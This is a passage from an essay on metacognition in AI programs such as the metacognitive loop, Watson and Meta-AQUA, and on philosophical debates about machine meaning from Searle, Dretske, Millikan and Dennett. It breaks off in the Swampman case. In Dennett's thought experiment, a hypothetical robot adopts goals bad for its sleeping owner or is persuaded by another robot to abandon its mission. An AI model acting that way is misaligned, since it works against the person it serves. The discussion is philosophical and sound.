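Meta-AQUA's patterns describe ways that one kind of reasoning goes wrong. Anderson and Perlis, in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005), wanted a general remedy for *brittleness*, the tendency of programs to fail completely when circumstances depart slightly from what their designers expected. One of their examples is a driverless vehicle in a desert race that kept trying to drive through a fence it couldn't detect. They suggest that representing that it was supposed to be moving forward, and registering that it wasn't, would have been a first step towards recovery.

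Designers could try to foresee every such problem. Anderson and Perlis doubt that this will work in the long run, and prefer to give the system a way to deal with problems that nobody foresaw. They call it the *metacognitive loop*, and it has three steps:

- **Note an anomaly.** The system keeps expectations about how things should go and compares them with what happens.
- **Assess it.** The system looks the anomaly up in a list of types, each with a set of possible responses, and chooses one in the light of the time available and other factors. If no type fits, it falls back on asking for help, trial and error, postponing the task, giving up or ignoring the problem.
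- **Guide the response into place.** The system may only have to add a belief, or it may have to retrain one of its own components. It goes on monitoring, so a remedy that doesn't work counts as a new anomaly.

Suppose a woman waiting in a restaurant expects to see a friend at noon. At noon she infers "I see my friend" from that expectation, but she looks and forms the belief "I don't see my friend". She classes this contradiction, the anomaly, as a missed appointment, and the first response on the list is to telephone. Anderson and Perlis implement this in a logic in which every inference takes one clock tick, so the system can draw conclusions about what it has and hasn't concluded so far. It can also detect that it has spent too long on a problem.

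In their simplest experiment they used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. They put three kinds of standard learner in an 8 × 8 grid with rewards in two opposite corners. After 10,000 actions, each had a good but not optimal *policy*, meaning a rule for what to do in each square. On turn 10,001 they changed the values of the rewards. The larger the change, the worse the learners did afterwards.

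They then added a monitor that formed expectations about the average reward per turn, the average time between rewards, and the reward in each square. The simple version discarded the whole policy and learned a new one after three violations of these expectations. Anderson and Perlis themselves call this version "somewhat stupid", but it did better than standard learning after large changes. A more sophisticated version chose between doing nothing, making a small adjustment and learning everything afresh. If rewards started to take longer to arrive, it first treated this as a sign that it was going round in circles and temporarily tried more unusual moves. If that didn't help, or if the size of the rewards had also changed, it treated the world as changed and started learning a new policy.

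The sophisticated version did best overall but underperformed after medium-sized changes. That is hard to reconcile with the article's earlier claim that such a learner can always do at least as well as a standard one, unless it underperformed relative to the simple monitor. The experiment also used a very small world, and the learners used for comparison could not detect change. It therefore gives good evidence that a crude monitor can help after a sudden, large change, but little evidence of how far the approach would extend.

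Unlike Meta-AQUA, the program in this experiment learned from its own experience how much reward to expect, which bears on whether the metacognition belonged to it or to its designers. The experimenters chose which three quantities to track and what the program could do about a surprise, but what counted as a surprise depended on the program's history.

Anderson and Perlis also describe ALFRED, a program that takes instructions in English about moving trains. If a user tells it to "send the Metro to Boston", it says it doesn't know the word "Metro" and asks what it means. Once the user explains that this is another name for the Metroliner, ALFRED carries out the order. Its programmers determined the form of the reply, but whether the reply is true depends on ALFRED's vocabulary at that moment, which ALFRED checks before replying. An ordinary error message can be just as accurate, but ALFRED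 also uses the information to decide what to ask and what to learn.

In the general design, almost any component may change as the system learns, except the module that runs the loop. Anderson and Perlis call the possibility of training that module too "intriguing" but do not pursue it. The module has the same role as Maes's unmodifiable kernel. Turing likewise admitted that the basic rules of a learning machine stay the same.

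### When is it worth thinking longer?

A monitor can also waste time. Anderson and Perlis object to approaches that assume that reasoning about reasoning takes hardly any time, and they keep their own loop simple for that reason. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated the decision to go on thinking as a choice like any other. On their account, a computation is worth the improvement it can be expected to make in the choice of action, minus the cost of the time it takes:

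value of computation = (expected value of the action chosen after computing) − (expected value of the action that looks best now) − (cost of time)

Suppose a program plans routes for a delivery van. Route A takes 30 minutes. Route B takes 20 minutes with probability 0.25 and 36 minutes with probability 0.75, which makes 32 on average. If the program has to choose now, it chooses A. A more detailed calculation would show which time B would take. The program would then choose B if it took 20 minutes and A otherwise, for an average of 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 30 = 27.5 minutes. The calculation therefore saves 2.5 minutes of driving on average. If it takes one minute while the van waits, the net saving is 1.5 minutes and the program should do it. If it takes four, the program should skip it and send the van along A.

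If B could never take less than 31 minutes, the calculation would have no value, however informative it was, because the program would choose A anyway. Russell and Wefald could therefore say precisely when a program should stop thinking. The difficulty about time partly remains, because working out the value of a computation is itself a computation, so in practice their programs used quick approximations.

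The program can use its own record to estimate how long a calculation will take and how often such calculations have changed its decision. People supply the *utilities*, the numbers that represent how good each outcome is. In the example, somebody decided that the program should save minutes rather than fuel, and that a minute of waiting matters as much as a minute of driving. If the van carried ice cream on a hot day, that second assumption might be wrong, but the calculation would not reveal the error. The program judges whether more thought would serve a goal that its designer or user has chosen.

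PRODIGY, a problem-solving program from the same period, made a similar trade-off in how it searched for solutions. As Nolte and colleagues describe it, one module proposed new rules for guiding the search. It kept a rule only if, based on records of past problems, the rule was expected to save more search time than it took to check whether it applied, so nobody had to know in advance which rules would save time overall.

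In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful *Jeopardy!* champions. For each clue, Watson generated many candidate answers, and a large collection of scoring programs rated the evidence for each one. A statistical model combined each candidate's ratings into a confidence score. Watson tried to buzz only if the highest score exceeded a threshold.

On most clues, a right answer wins the clue's value and a wrong one loses the same amount. To maximize expected score, a player should answer whenever the chance of being right is above one half. But a player who is far behind near the end has to take risks, while a leader can safely stay silent, so Watson's threshold for answering varied with the scores and the clues remaining. IBM's engineers wrote the scoring programs and set the model's weights using Watson's results on old clues with known answers,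 so Watson resembled the quiz program that learned its confidence rule from its own record.

In the final round every player has to respond, so Watson couldn't skip the clue. It answered a clue about American cities with "Toronto", followed by five question marks to signal low confidence, which was appropriate because the answer was wrong. IBM had decided that Watson should signal low confidence with question marks, but the engineers could not have entered its confidence in this answer in advance, because they hadn't seen the clue.

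### What the architectures achieved

Researchers can learn about self-monitoring from a program that has no practical use. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who moved into artificial intelligence, argued in a survey of varieties of metacognition that some researchers want to build practical machines, while others have the scientific and philosophical aim of understanding what kinds of minds, natural or artificial, are possible. He thought the two groups have much the same work to do, since both must build working systems to test their ideas.

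Sloman and Catriona Kennedy designed a system in which two meta levels monitored each other. With a single meta level, nothing would monitor the meta level itself, and adding another above it would leave that new level unmonitored. As Nolte and colleagues explain, each meta level first learned which events normally occur in every cycle of the program's reasoning. If one of these events later failed to occur, the system looked for a damaged rule and restored it from a backup. Nobody listed the possible faults, because the system learned what was normal from its own operation. But a faulty meta level could not register the other's attempts to repair it, so Kennedy and Sloman concluded that a third meta level would be needed to monitor those attempts.

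SCADS (1998), by Jeff Shrager and Robert Siegler, is a psychological model of how children of four and five discover better ways to add. In 5 per cent of runs it slightly rearranged the steps of its own method, and it kept a variation if it was consistently more efficient. Shrager and Siegler tested whether it found the same strategies as children, and it matched children on several points.

Nolte and colleagues searched for all architectures of this broad kind that store records of their own processing over time and use them to improve. They found 101 reports on 35 architectures. Just over half of the architectures follow Nelson and Narens's division into an object level and a meta level, and nearly a fifth use a single level for both. The systems could diagnose errors, break out of loops, reuse earlier reasoning and, in some cases, explain how they had reached a result.

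There is much less evidence that self-monitoring *caused* any improvement. The reviewers found experiments comparing the same system with and without records of its own reasoning for only six of the architectures, or about 17 per cent. Five of the six, including Meta-AQUA, did better with the records. In one tutoring system, the proportion of valid resources retrieved was 98 per cent with the records and 71 per cent without. The sixth, ACT-R, generally did worse on a problem-solving task with its records switched on, except when the experimenters randomised the problems or made them smaller.

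The comparison is sometimes missing for a good reason. Without its meta level, SCADS would probably not learn at all, so the test would compare a working program with a broken one. But no report compared one architecture's self-monitoring with another's, and nearly all the tests used very restricted tasks, such as looking after plants on a board of 10 × 10 tiles. The only real-world experiment used a robot that played games about as hard as noughts and crosses. These programs show that people can build monitoring and control into a machine, and in a few cases that it helps. They give little reason to think it would help much outside the restricted tasks their designers had prepared.

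### The designer's categories and the program's diagnosis

The view that such programs reflect their designers' metacognition explains much of what they do. Cox chose the types of failure that Meta-AQUA distinguishes. ALFRED asks about unknown words because its programmers expected users to say things it wouldn't understand, and McCarthy took his categories from his own mind. The view also predicts that these systems will do badly when a failure fits none of their built-in patterns. They can't usefully diagnose such a failure, and the metacognitive loop can only fall back on general responses such as asking for help.

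Nobody, including Cox, knew that a particular step in a trace of Meta-AQUA's reasoning had gone wrong until the program compared the trace with its patterns, so the diagnosis was not one that Cox had already made. Putnam's defense of robots that learn had relied on their designers being unable to predict what they would do, but even a program with a fixed library of patterns can find a fault that its designer didn't know about.

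That is not enough to make the *judgement* Meta-AQUA's own. Cox set the standard that his program applied, just as the programmer wrote her quiz program's confidence rule by hand. This is harder to say of the learner on the grid, whose expectations came from its own rewards, or of Kennedy and Sloman's system, which learned what its normal operation looked like. Their designers chose what to compare, but the standard came from each program's own history.

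## 1980 to 1995: the argument that a machine's states mean only what people make them mean

One can accept that Meta-AQUA diagnosed its own errors and still deny that any of its states were about anything. John Searle gave the best-known argument for denying it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He attacked "strong AI", his term for the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. He did not object to "weak AI", which uses computers as tools for studying the mind.

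### The Chinese room

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but a program of this kind could answer that he didn't, because it stored a representation of what usually happens in restaurants.

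Searle imagines doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching some characters with others by their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the characters he hands back answers, but he doesn't know this. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Yet he understands no Chinese, and he concludes that a computer running the same program doesn't either, since it has nothing that he lacks.

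The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* entry describes a later version as a "derivation from axioms". Using the wording of Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, one can put it like this:

1. Programs are purely formal, or *syntactic*: they consist of rules for handling symbols by their shape.
2. Minds have contents. A thought is about something.
3. Syntax is not by itself sufficient for content.
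4. So running a program is not by itself sufficient for having a mind.

The Chinese room is meant to persuade us of premise 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies the wider target as functionalism, the view that a state's causal role makes it the mental state it is, whatever it is made of. Putnam takes a view of this kind when he claims that to know something is to have a state with the right connections to other states.

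Searle says that we are machines and that we think, and that an artifact with the same causal powers as a brain would think too. His argument therefore allows for a manufactured thing with metacognition of its own, but it rules out producing one by programming alone.

Suppose the rules are those of the quiz program, translated into Chinese. A question about a lake comes in. The man finds the matching entry, counts shared characters, works out a number, sees that it is below 0.7, and hands out the characters for "I'm not sure". Monitoring and control have both taken place, in the functional sense. But the man isn't unsure of anything, and he may know, in English, that the highest navigable lake in South America is Titicaca.

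Premise 3 covers every symbol in a program, including those that stand for the program's own symbols, as in Davis's meta-rules and Meta-AQUA's trace. If the symbols in the original rules and steps are not about anything, it is hard to see how more symbols of the same kind could be about those symbols. We read the trace as a record of reasoning, just as we read the coded story as a story about a dog. Searle says that the intentionality computers appear to have is "solely in the minds of those who program them and ...".

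This gives the sceptic a much more general argument than the one based on who wrote the rules. It makes no difference to Searle that version B learned its confidence rule and version A did not, because both rules are for handling shapes.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

Searle had tried the example on people in artificial intelligence and collected their answers. According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of characters, and it is the whole system that understands Chinese. The quiz version makes this reply more tempting, because if "I'm not sure" expresses anybody's doubt, it can't be the man's.

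Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender might say that he now contains two subsystems, one for each language. Searle replies that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He thinks the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough is what's in dispute. He says we would have to credit his stomach with understanding on the same grounds, because at some level of description it too processes information.

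The memorising answer is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that if the man doesn't understand, nothing going on inside him does. The philosopher Ned Block rejects that assumption. *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, explains his view that the man unknowingly carries out the workings of a system that understands Chinese. This shows only that the example leaves room for such a system, and gives no reason to think there is one.

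The *robot reply* puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols are connected to the world. Searle points out that this already concedes that handling symbols isn't enough. He then imagines himself back in the room, where some of the characters he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the legs. He doesn't know this, and to him they are only more shapes. The same would be true of a sensor inside the robot. McCarthy wanted a machine to know that its battery was low, but Searle would receive the battery reading as another character he didn't understand.

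The man's ignorance is weaker evidence against the robot reply. On that view, meaning lies in the connection between the cards and whatever causes them to arrive, and from inside the room he can see only the cards.

### Does a computer compute by itself?

In the Chinese room argument, Searle accepted that a computer handles symbols and denied only that the symbols mean anything. By his 1990 lecture he had decided that this conceded too much, and he argued that even the symbols depend on an observer.

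A computer contains only physical states, which people treat as 0s and 1s. An engineer might use 4 volts for one digit and 7 volts for the other, but could have done the reverse. Searle contrasts computers with carburettors and thermostats, which we define by their physical effects. Some writers say that you could make a computer out of pigeons, but nobody thinks you could make a carburettor out of them. Searle claims that, on the standard textbook definition of computation, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's structure.

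If he is right, the quiz program has an object level and a meta level only because people interpret it that way. The circuit has changing voltages, and we describe one part of it as searching and another as checking the search.

The wall is a poor example, though. Deleting the relevant entry, whichever it was, would lower the quiz program's confidence, and no part of the wall depends on another part in that way. Searle thinks a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, and he mentions unpublished work by Brian Cantwell Smith, the designer of 3-Lisp, and others who wanted the definition to require causal relations among a program's states. But he denies that this would make computation independent of an observer. He suggests, in effect, that we might find a rock shaped exactly like a chair, but it would function as a chair only for someone who used it as one.

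That concession does not affect the question of dependence, because whether one voltage changes when another does is a matter of physics and requires no interpretation. On Searle's view, an observer is needed only to make the voltage a *confidence*.

Searle also accounts for why we explain what computers do by citing their programs, as when we say that the quiz program passed because its threshold is 0.7. He takes such explanations to combine the physics of the machine with the intentions of its programmers. He compares them to saying that a book opens with a remark about happy families because it is Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*. This account fits version A very well but version B less well, since B passes on rivers because of its own mistakes and not because anyone intended it to.

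### If minds are computers too

In *Computationalism*, Dietrich (1990) asks what follows if computationalism, the hypothesis that cognition is the computation of functions, is true. He doesn't argue that it is, and says that only research can settle that. One consequence is that people have no special property that connects their thoughts to the world and that computers lack. Both would have intentionality, and so, in a modest way, would a thermostat.

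His reason is that we can't explain a computation without saying what its states stand for. He compares two devices that give the product of any two numbers up to some limit. Given 4 × 7, one adds up four sevens, and the other looks up the answer in a stored table. He says only the adding device is a multiplier, because somebody had to know the products already to fill in the table. To say what the adding device is doing, we have to treat its successive states as running totals. If human thinking is computation, psychologists have to say what our states stand for, for the same reason.

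Dietrich's argument would not persuade Searle, who denies that thinking is computation and had said that a theory is refuted if it implies that thermostats have beliefs. Searle might also object that Dietrich makes meaning depend on an observer again, since Dietrich says that computational explanations are relative to what theorists understand and find satisfactory. Dietrich's answer is that this is true of all explanations. His argument works better against people who hold both that the mind is a computer and that a computer's states mean only what people make them mean. If Dietrich is right, they have to give up one of these claims.

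Dietrich also considers a more demanding idea of intentionality, on which a system must understand its own symbols. If it understood them by means of further symbols, it would have to understand those too, and so on without end. He uses this regress to cast doubt on the whole notion. The regress also counts against the hope that a self-monitoring system's meta level might give meaning to an object level that had none, because a monitor that reads the symbols below it needs meaningful symbols of its own.

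### Dretske: meaning through learning

Fred Dretske agreed with Searle about the computers of the day. In *Machines and the mental* (1985), he says, in a passage Dietrich quotes, that we need to know what a system's symbols mean "to the system performing the operations", and not just what interpretation someone has given them. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he denies that computers even do arithmetic, because they manipulate electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical meanings. By this standard, it is the programmer who calculates a confidence, using version A as she might use an abacus.

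But Dretske thought that what was missing could be added. In the essay quoted in the Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi notes, he asks for a recipe for making a thought out of parts we already understand. The ingredients can't include anyone's interpretations, because that would be like making candy out of candy.

His 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* gives the recipe. It goes roughly like this.

1. **Start with a natural sign.** Smoke indicates fire and a compass needle indicates magnetic north. In Dretske's strict sense, a state indicates a condition only if, given the background circumstances, it never occurs without that condition. No one has to interpret it.
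2. **Make error possible.** Indication alone can't be mistaken, because a state that occurs without the condition simply doesn't indicate it. Egan, in *How to Think About Mental Content*, quotes Dretske's view that a system needs the "power to misrepresent" before its successes amount to anything like meaning. So the state must have the *job* of indicating something, a job it can fail to do.
3. **Let the system's own learning assign the job.** This happens when learning gives the state control over some piece of behaviour *because* of what it indicates.

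A kitten might have a brain state that occurs whenever it hears a tin opener. At first the state has no particular effect. But running to the kitchen at that sound turns out to bring food, and after a few weeks the state makes the kitten run. The sound is the *triggering cause* of each run, but it doesn't explain why the state leads to running rather than hiding. The explanation is what Dretske calls the *structuring cause*, the events that set up the connection. Here these are the kitten's own experiences, in which the state occurred when the tin opener was used and food followed. If a coffee grinder later sets off the state, the kitten is mistaken by a standard that nobody gave it.

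Dretske insists that the meaning must help to explain the behaviour. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the words she is singing may have a meaning, but it does not help to explain why the glass breaks. The kitten's case may not be so different. If the state had coincided with the tin opener twenty times by luck, the kitten would still have learned to run. A critic can say that the past coincidences alone explain why it runs, and that the general fact that the state indicates a tin opener adds nothing to the explanation.

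### Hand-written and learned confidence

In version A, high confidence makes the program answer because the programmer connected the two. She did so because she believed that entries sharing many words with the question are usually right. What the number indicates helps explain the connection only through her beliefs, so the structuring cause is her decision. On Dretske's account, therefore, version A's confidence has no meaning of its own, and neither do Meta-AQUA's hand-written patterns of failure, though they were useful.

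Suppose version B has an internal state that is on whenever the question is about a river, and that at first has no influence. B gets most of the river questions wrong during practice, so the fitting procedure gives the state a negative weight, and B starts to pass on river questions. The state gained its influence because it went with mistakes in B's own record, which is at least very close to what Dretske asks for. Dietrich remarks in a note that computers can learn even though they are supposed to lack intentionality. He means this as a difficulty for Dretske, but one could equally take it as a reason to think that some computers have intentionality.

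There are two reasons for caution. Under Dretske's definition, a confidence of 0.8 can't indicate that an answer is right, since two in ten such answers are wrong. We would have to relax the definition or say that the number indicates something else, such as a kind of search that usually succeeds. The kitten also differs from B because it has a use for the food it learned to get, while B gets only points.

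B's learned confidence seems to be about matching the answer key rather than being right, because if the key wrongly listed the Danube as flowing into the Caspian, B would learn to give low confidence to a correct entry. The program that learned to imitate its programmer's hunches is a more extreme case. Its states might well acquire a meaning of their own through learning, but that meaning would be something like "she would doubt this one", which is about the programmer's opinion.

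Copying raises a problem that hardly comes up with kittens. If the programmer copies B's finished formula onto a new machine, the new machine skips the same questions as B but has never got a river wrong, so it is unclear whether its confidence means anything. Dretske could say that the copy inherits the meaning, since B's record also explains how the copy is wired. But if the programmer read B's log, worked out the weights on paper and typed them in, B's record would still be part of the explanation, even though the program was written by hand. Dretske's distinction between learned and hand-written programs is rather blurred in cases like these, though it is clear at the extremes.

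### A flag that reads "memory full"

These arguments concern meaning in general, but a machine's states about itself may depend less on its users than its states about the world do. Suppose the quiz program has room for 10,000 entries. When the last space is taken, an internal flag changes from 0 to 1, and the program then deletes its least-used entry before storing another. It would keep doing this even if nobody were left who could read the flag. By contrast, the words "Lake Titicaca" in its store are connected to a lake in the Andes only through the people who typed them and the people who read them.

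Dietrich gives an example that supports this. To evaluate the expression (+ x 1) in the programming language Lisp, a computer has to look up what *x* currently stands for. Suppose it finds the expression "6". People usually take *x* to represent the number six, but the machine has to treat *x* as standing for the expression "6" to continue. Dietrich concludes that *x* has a meaning for the machine, although the machine isn't conscious of it. Sloman (1985), in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, likewise argues that computers can manipulate symbols that they themselves understand, and that even computers without AI programs have a significant part of what characterises human understanding. If Dietrich is right, a program's symbols for its own symbols could mean something to it even when its symbols for hamburgers do not.

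Suppose the man in the Chinese room has a rule to hand out a certain card when his tray is full. He can't read the card, but he knows that the tray is full. In the hamburger example, his ignorance was supposed to convince us that the program supplied no understanding, but here he knows the relevant fact. Searle can reply that the man knows it because he has eyes and reads English, and that a program provides neither. That is a fair answer, but it means that the example gives premise 3 little support.

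Searle doesn't discuss a flag of this sort, but his 1990 argument implies an answer. It is a physical fact that one voltage in the circuit depends on others. But "memory", "entry" and "full" are computational terms, and on his view they apply to the circuit only because people use it in a certain way. Lake Titicaca would exist even if nobody had ever described it, but without users the circuit would not be a full memory. So on Searle's view the flag depends on people more than the word for the lake does, because they supply both the sign and the thing it signifies.

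One could resist this by describing the flag by its physical effects, as Searle allows for thermostats. The flag would then be like the float in a cistern, which shuts off the water when the tank is full, and anyone could find out what it tracked. Searle would accept this description but deny that the float is about the water. He thinks we talk this way about artifacts, as when we say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, because our tools are extensions of our purposes.

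Dretske would go further and say that the flag indicates something whether or not anyone reads it. *Dretske's Compass*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, sets out his argument that even a compass has a kind of original intentionality, because it indicates magnetic north and not the habitat of polar bears, though the two may lie in the same direction. But a compass indicates something in the outside world, and a machine could do the same. The flag has an advantage over the words "Lake Titicaca" because it is causally connected to what it tracks, and a sensor would connect a machine to a lake in the same way. The flag seems special only because a program without sensors has no such connections except to itself.

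Dretske also denies that indication amounts to meaning, because meaning allows for error. Suppose a technician doubles the memory to 20,000 entries but forgets to change the limit at which the flag goes up, so that it now goes up when the memory is half empty. This is a false alarm if the flag's job is to signal a full memory, but it is correct if the job is to signal that the program has stored 10,000 entries. The wiring is consistent with both jobs, and only the designer's purpose determines which one the flag has. The flag's connection with the memory is therefore the machine's own, but the content "memory full" still comes from the designer.

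The answer changes if the program learned to use the flag. Suppose it started with many internal states that did nothing, one of which happened to go up after 10,000 entries. Any fact it tried to store after that was lost, and these losses later lowered its score. Eventually it learned to delete old entries when that state went up. After the technician's visit, the state would go up with plenty of room left, which would be a mistake by the standard that the program's own losses had set. The program might learn to stop making this mistake once the needless deletions also lowered its score.

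## From 1984: the reply that human minds were designed too

In Dretske's account, a creature's internal states get their functions from its own learning, but some states have functions before any learning has happened. A newborn baby cries when it is hungry, though nobody designed that connection and the baby has had no time to learn it. If a state like that is about anything, its meaning must come from something else. In her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan proposed that it comes from the history of natural selection.

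### What a heart is for

A thing's *proper function*, in Millikan's sense, is what it is for, which depends on the history that explains why the thing exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Hearts exist today because pumping, not the noise, helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, so pumping is their proper function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function because it has the same ancestry as healthy ones.

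This leaves room for error, which Dretske thought any account of meaning needed. A frog's eye sends a signal when something small and dark moves past, and the frog snaps at it. If an experimenter tosses a lead pellet, the frog swallows that too. Millikan bases the signal's meaning on what it is used for. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when it brought them food, so the signal means, roughly, that there is food over there. When a pellet sets it off, the signal is false, even though no person decided what it should mean.

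Things that have never existed before can also have proper functions. A chameleon's skin has a mechanism for matching its surroundings. If the animal sits on a pattern that no chameleon has met, its new colouring has the function of matching that pattern, which it gets from the mechanism that produced it. By the same reasoning, a doubt that nobody has had before, say about a friend's new telephone number, could have a function. The brain would only need a mechanism whose function is to produce doubts when memory is likely to be wrong.

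Artifacts also have proper functions, because they exist to do what their makers wanted. The hand-written confidence number in version A of the quiz program is an example, since its function is to track whether an answer is right. So on Millikan's account, the number and the person's doubt both have functions, but they differ in the kind of history that gave them those functions.

### A vending machine moves to Panama

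Daniel Dennett argued that this difference matters much less than most people assume. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), he starts with an American soft-drink machine. Its coin tester enters a state he calls Q when someone inserts a US quarter. A metal blank of the right size and weight also puts it into Q. The physics of the tester is the same in both cases, and we call the second a mistake only because the machine's makers and owners want quarters.

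Now somebody ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and ordinary vending machines can't distinguish the two. Although nothing inside the machine has changed, the internal state that used to register a US quarter registers a quarter-balboa in Panama, and a US quarter counts as a fake.

Dennett agrees with Millikan that when the change happens depends on why the machine is there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, it is right the first time it accepts one. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing in particular, although somebody may soon find a use for it. Giving the machine a memory of sorts doesn't obviously help. Dennett asks whether it would matter if the machine had a counter that stood at 1,435,792 when it left the United States.

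The same thing could happen to self-monitoring. Suppose a school acquires version A, and the teachers use its confidence number only to predict how easy their pupils will find each question, which it does well. If the number is high for a question that every pupil gets wrong, the teachers will call this a mistake, even if the program found the right answer. The number used to be about the program's own chance of success and is now about the pupils, though the code hasn't changed. It still depends on the program's search, but it counted as *self*-monitoring only because of how people used it.

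The philosophers Dennett was arguing with could accept nearly all of this. When he first raised the example, Jerry Fodor told him it was irrelevant because artifacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett's real claim was that people are in the same position as the vending machine.

### The robot and its sleeping owner

To support that claim, he imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can get there only by lying unconscious in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for over 400 years. A fixed installation would be simpler, but it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a road through it. So the person builds a giant robot with the capsule inside.

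The owner can't steer while asleep, so the robot has to make its own plans, find fuel and anticipate danger. If other people have built similar robots, it will also have to compete with them for supplies and decide when to cooperate. It may adopt goals that take a century to achieve and turn out to be bad for its owner. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission.

Dennett thinks a robot like this would almost certainly need a great deal of self-monitoring. It could report its internal states and, unlike the vending machine, offer opinions about what they mean. He says we should treat those opinions as probably the best evidence we could easily get.

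Someone who believes that no artifact can have more than derived intentionality must say that all the robot's meanings are borrowed from its owner. But the biologist Richard Dawkins had described animals, including us, as "survival machines" for their genes. Our bodies and brains are structured as they are because that structure helped pass genes to the next generation. We also form plans of our own, and some of them, such as not having children, do our genes no good. Having been designed therefore can't make the robot's meanings derived unless our own origin makes ours derived too.

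Dennett himself concludes that our intentionality is derived. A shopping list in the head, he says, has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper, because both get their meaning from their role in some larger scheme of purposes. Dretske instead told Dennett that an artifact could acquire original intentionality by learning, but could not have it from the moment of its creation. Putnam had already pointed out that we might turn out to be artifacts, but Dennett's version is harder to dismiss because it relies on evolution rather than a hypothetical.

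If, as Dennett concludes, what a state means depends on its history and surroundings, a person can't find out for certain what her thoughts mean by looking inward, just as the vending machine couldn't detect that it was in Panama. Dennett accepts that we have no guaranteed *privileged access* to such facts, meaning no guarantee that we know them better than an outsider does. This limits metacognition less than one might expect, because a student who notices that she hasn't taken in a page has to know how her reading is going, but doesn't need a theory of what makes her thoughts be about the page.

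### Searle on the thirsty lawn

Searle would reject the comparison with evolution because he distinguishes real intentionality from *as-if* intentionality, which he considers a figure of speech rather than a weak kind of intentionality. A thirsty man really wants water. The French sentence "J'ai soif" is about thirst too, but only because French speakers use it that way. A lawn that someone calls thirsty wants nothing, and nobody has given it a meaning. It only behaves, in one respect, as if it wanted water.

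Talk of what natural selection "wants" is also a figure of speech. A map can borrow its meaning from a mapmaker because the mapmaker has thoughts. Natural selection has no thoughts, so our thoughts can't borrow their meaning from it.

Dennett had anticipated the problem and asked how the literal could depend on the metaphorical. He answers that selection can respond to reasons without representing them. One of his examples comes close to self-monitoring. A biochemistry textbook says that an enzyme that helps cells assemble proteins "corrects its own errors". The cell ends up with only about one error in 3,000. The enzyme doesn't represent anything as an error. But enzymes with this ability spread because the things they removed *were* errors, so describing those things as errors is part of explaining why the enzymes exist.

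This shows that a reason for checking can exist without anyone understanding it. It doesn't establish Dennett's claim that our thoughts get their meaning from evolution "in just the same way" as books and maps get theirs from us. Nobody decided what the enzyme was for in the way that someone decides what a map's symbols stand for, so Searle seems to be right on this point.

But Searle's reply is of little use to someone who thinks that a machine's metacognition must belong to its designer. He thinks the robot's problem is that it lacks the causal powers of a brain, and that it doesn't matter whether anyone designed it. The same robot would still lack those powers if it had come together by chance in a scrapyard.

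### How exactly selection fixes a meaning

Fodor objected instead that selection can't settle exactly what a state means. Where frogs evolved, nearly every small dark moving thing was a fly. A frog that snapped at flies therefore snapped at small dark moving things, and it left just as many offspring whichever way we describe its behavior. So the same history fits a signal that means "fly" and one that means "small dark moving thing", though only the second would be true when a moving pellet triggered it.

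Millikan can answer that frogs survived because the flies were food, not because they were dark. That narrows the choice, but it doesn't obviously decide between "fly", "insect" and "food". Dennett thinks there is often no fact of the matter, for people as well as frogs. He imagines a tribe who call the explosive gas in their marshes "glug". All the glug they have come across so far has been methane. When a visitor shows them acetylene, a related gas, they call that glug too. Nothing in their past or their habits determines whether this is a mistake, and Dennett says nothing else does either.

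A little vagueness about flies may be harmless, but it can be serious for self-monitoring. Suppose an animal turns back from gaps too wide for it to jump. Its hesitation might mean "I would fall", which is about the animal itself, or only "that gap is wide". If all its ancestors could jump equally far, the ones that fell were always those that tried the wide gaps, so the history of selection would support both readings.

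Some evolutionary histories do separate the two. A lame or exhausted animal will fall at a gap it could normally clear. If the mechanism spread because it made animals hesitate more when they were in bad condition, then its signal can't be only about the width of the gap. It may still be unclear whether the signal means "I would fall" or "my legs are weak", but both are about the animal, so this uncertainty doesn't affect whether the animal is monitoring itself.

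The same applies to version B of the quiz program, which learned from its record to pass on questions about rivers. If its encyclopedia never changed during practice, its history doesn't show whether it learned "river questions are hard" or "I am bad at river questions". Suppose instead that the programmer kept removing and restoring the entries on rivers, and that B learned to pass only while they were missing. The difficulty of the questions wouldn't explain that pattern, since the questions stayed the same. It would be much more plausible that a state B acquired in this way was about B.

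### Swampman

Also in 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson invented a case that challenges any theory that relies on history. Lightning strikes a swamp where Davidson is standing and destroys his body. By coincidence, it also turns a dead tree into a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and goes on writing his articles.

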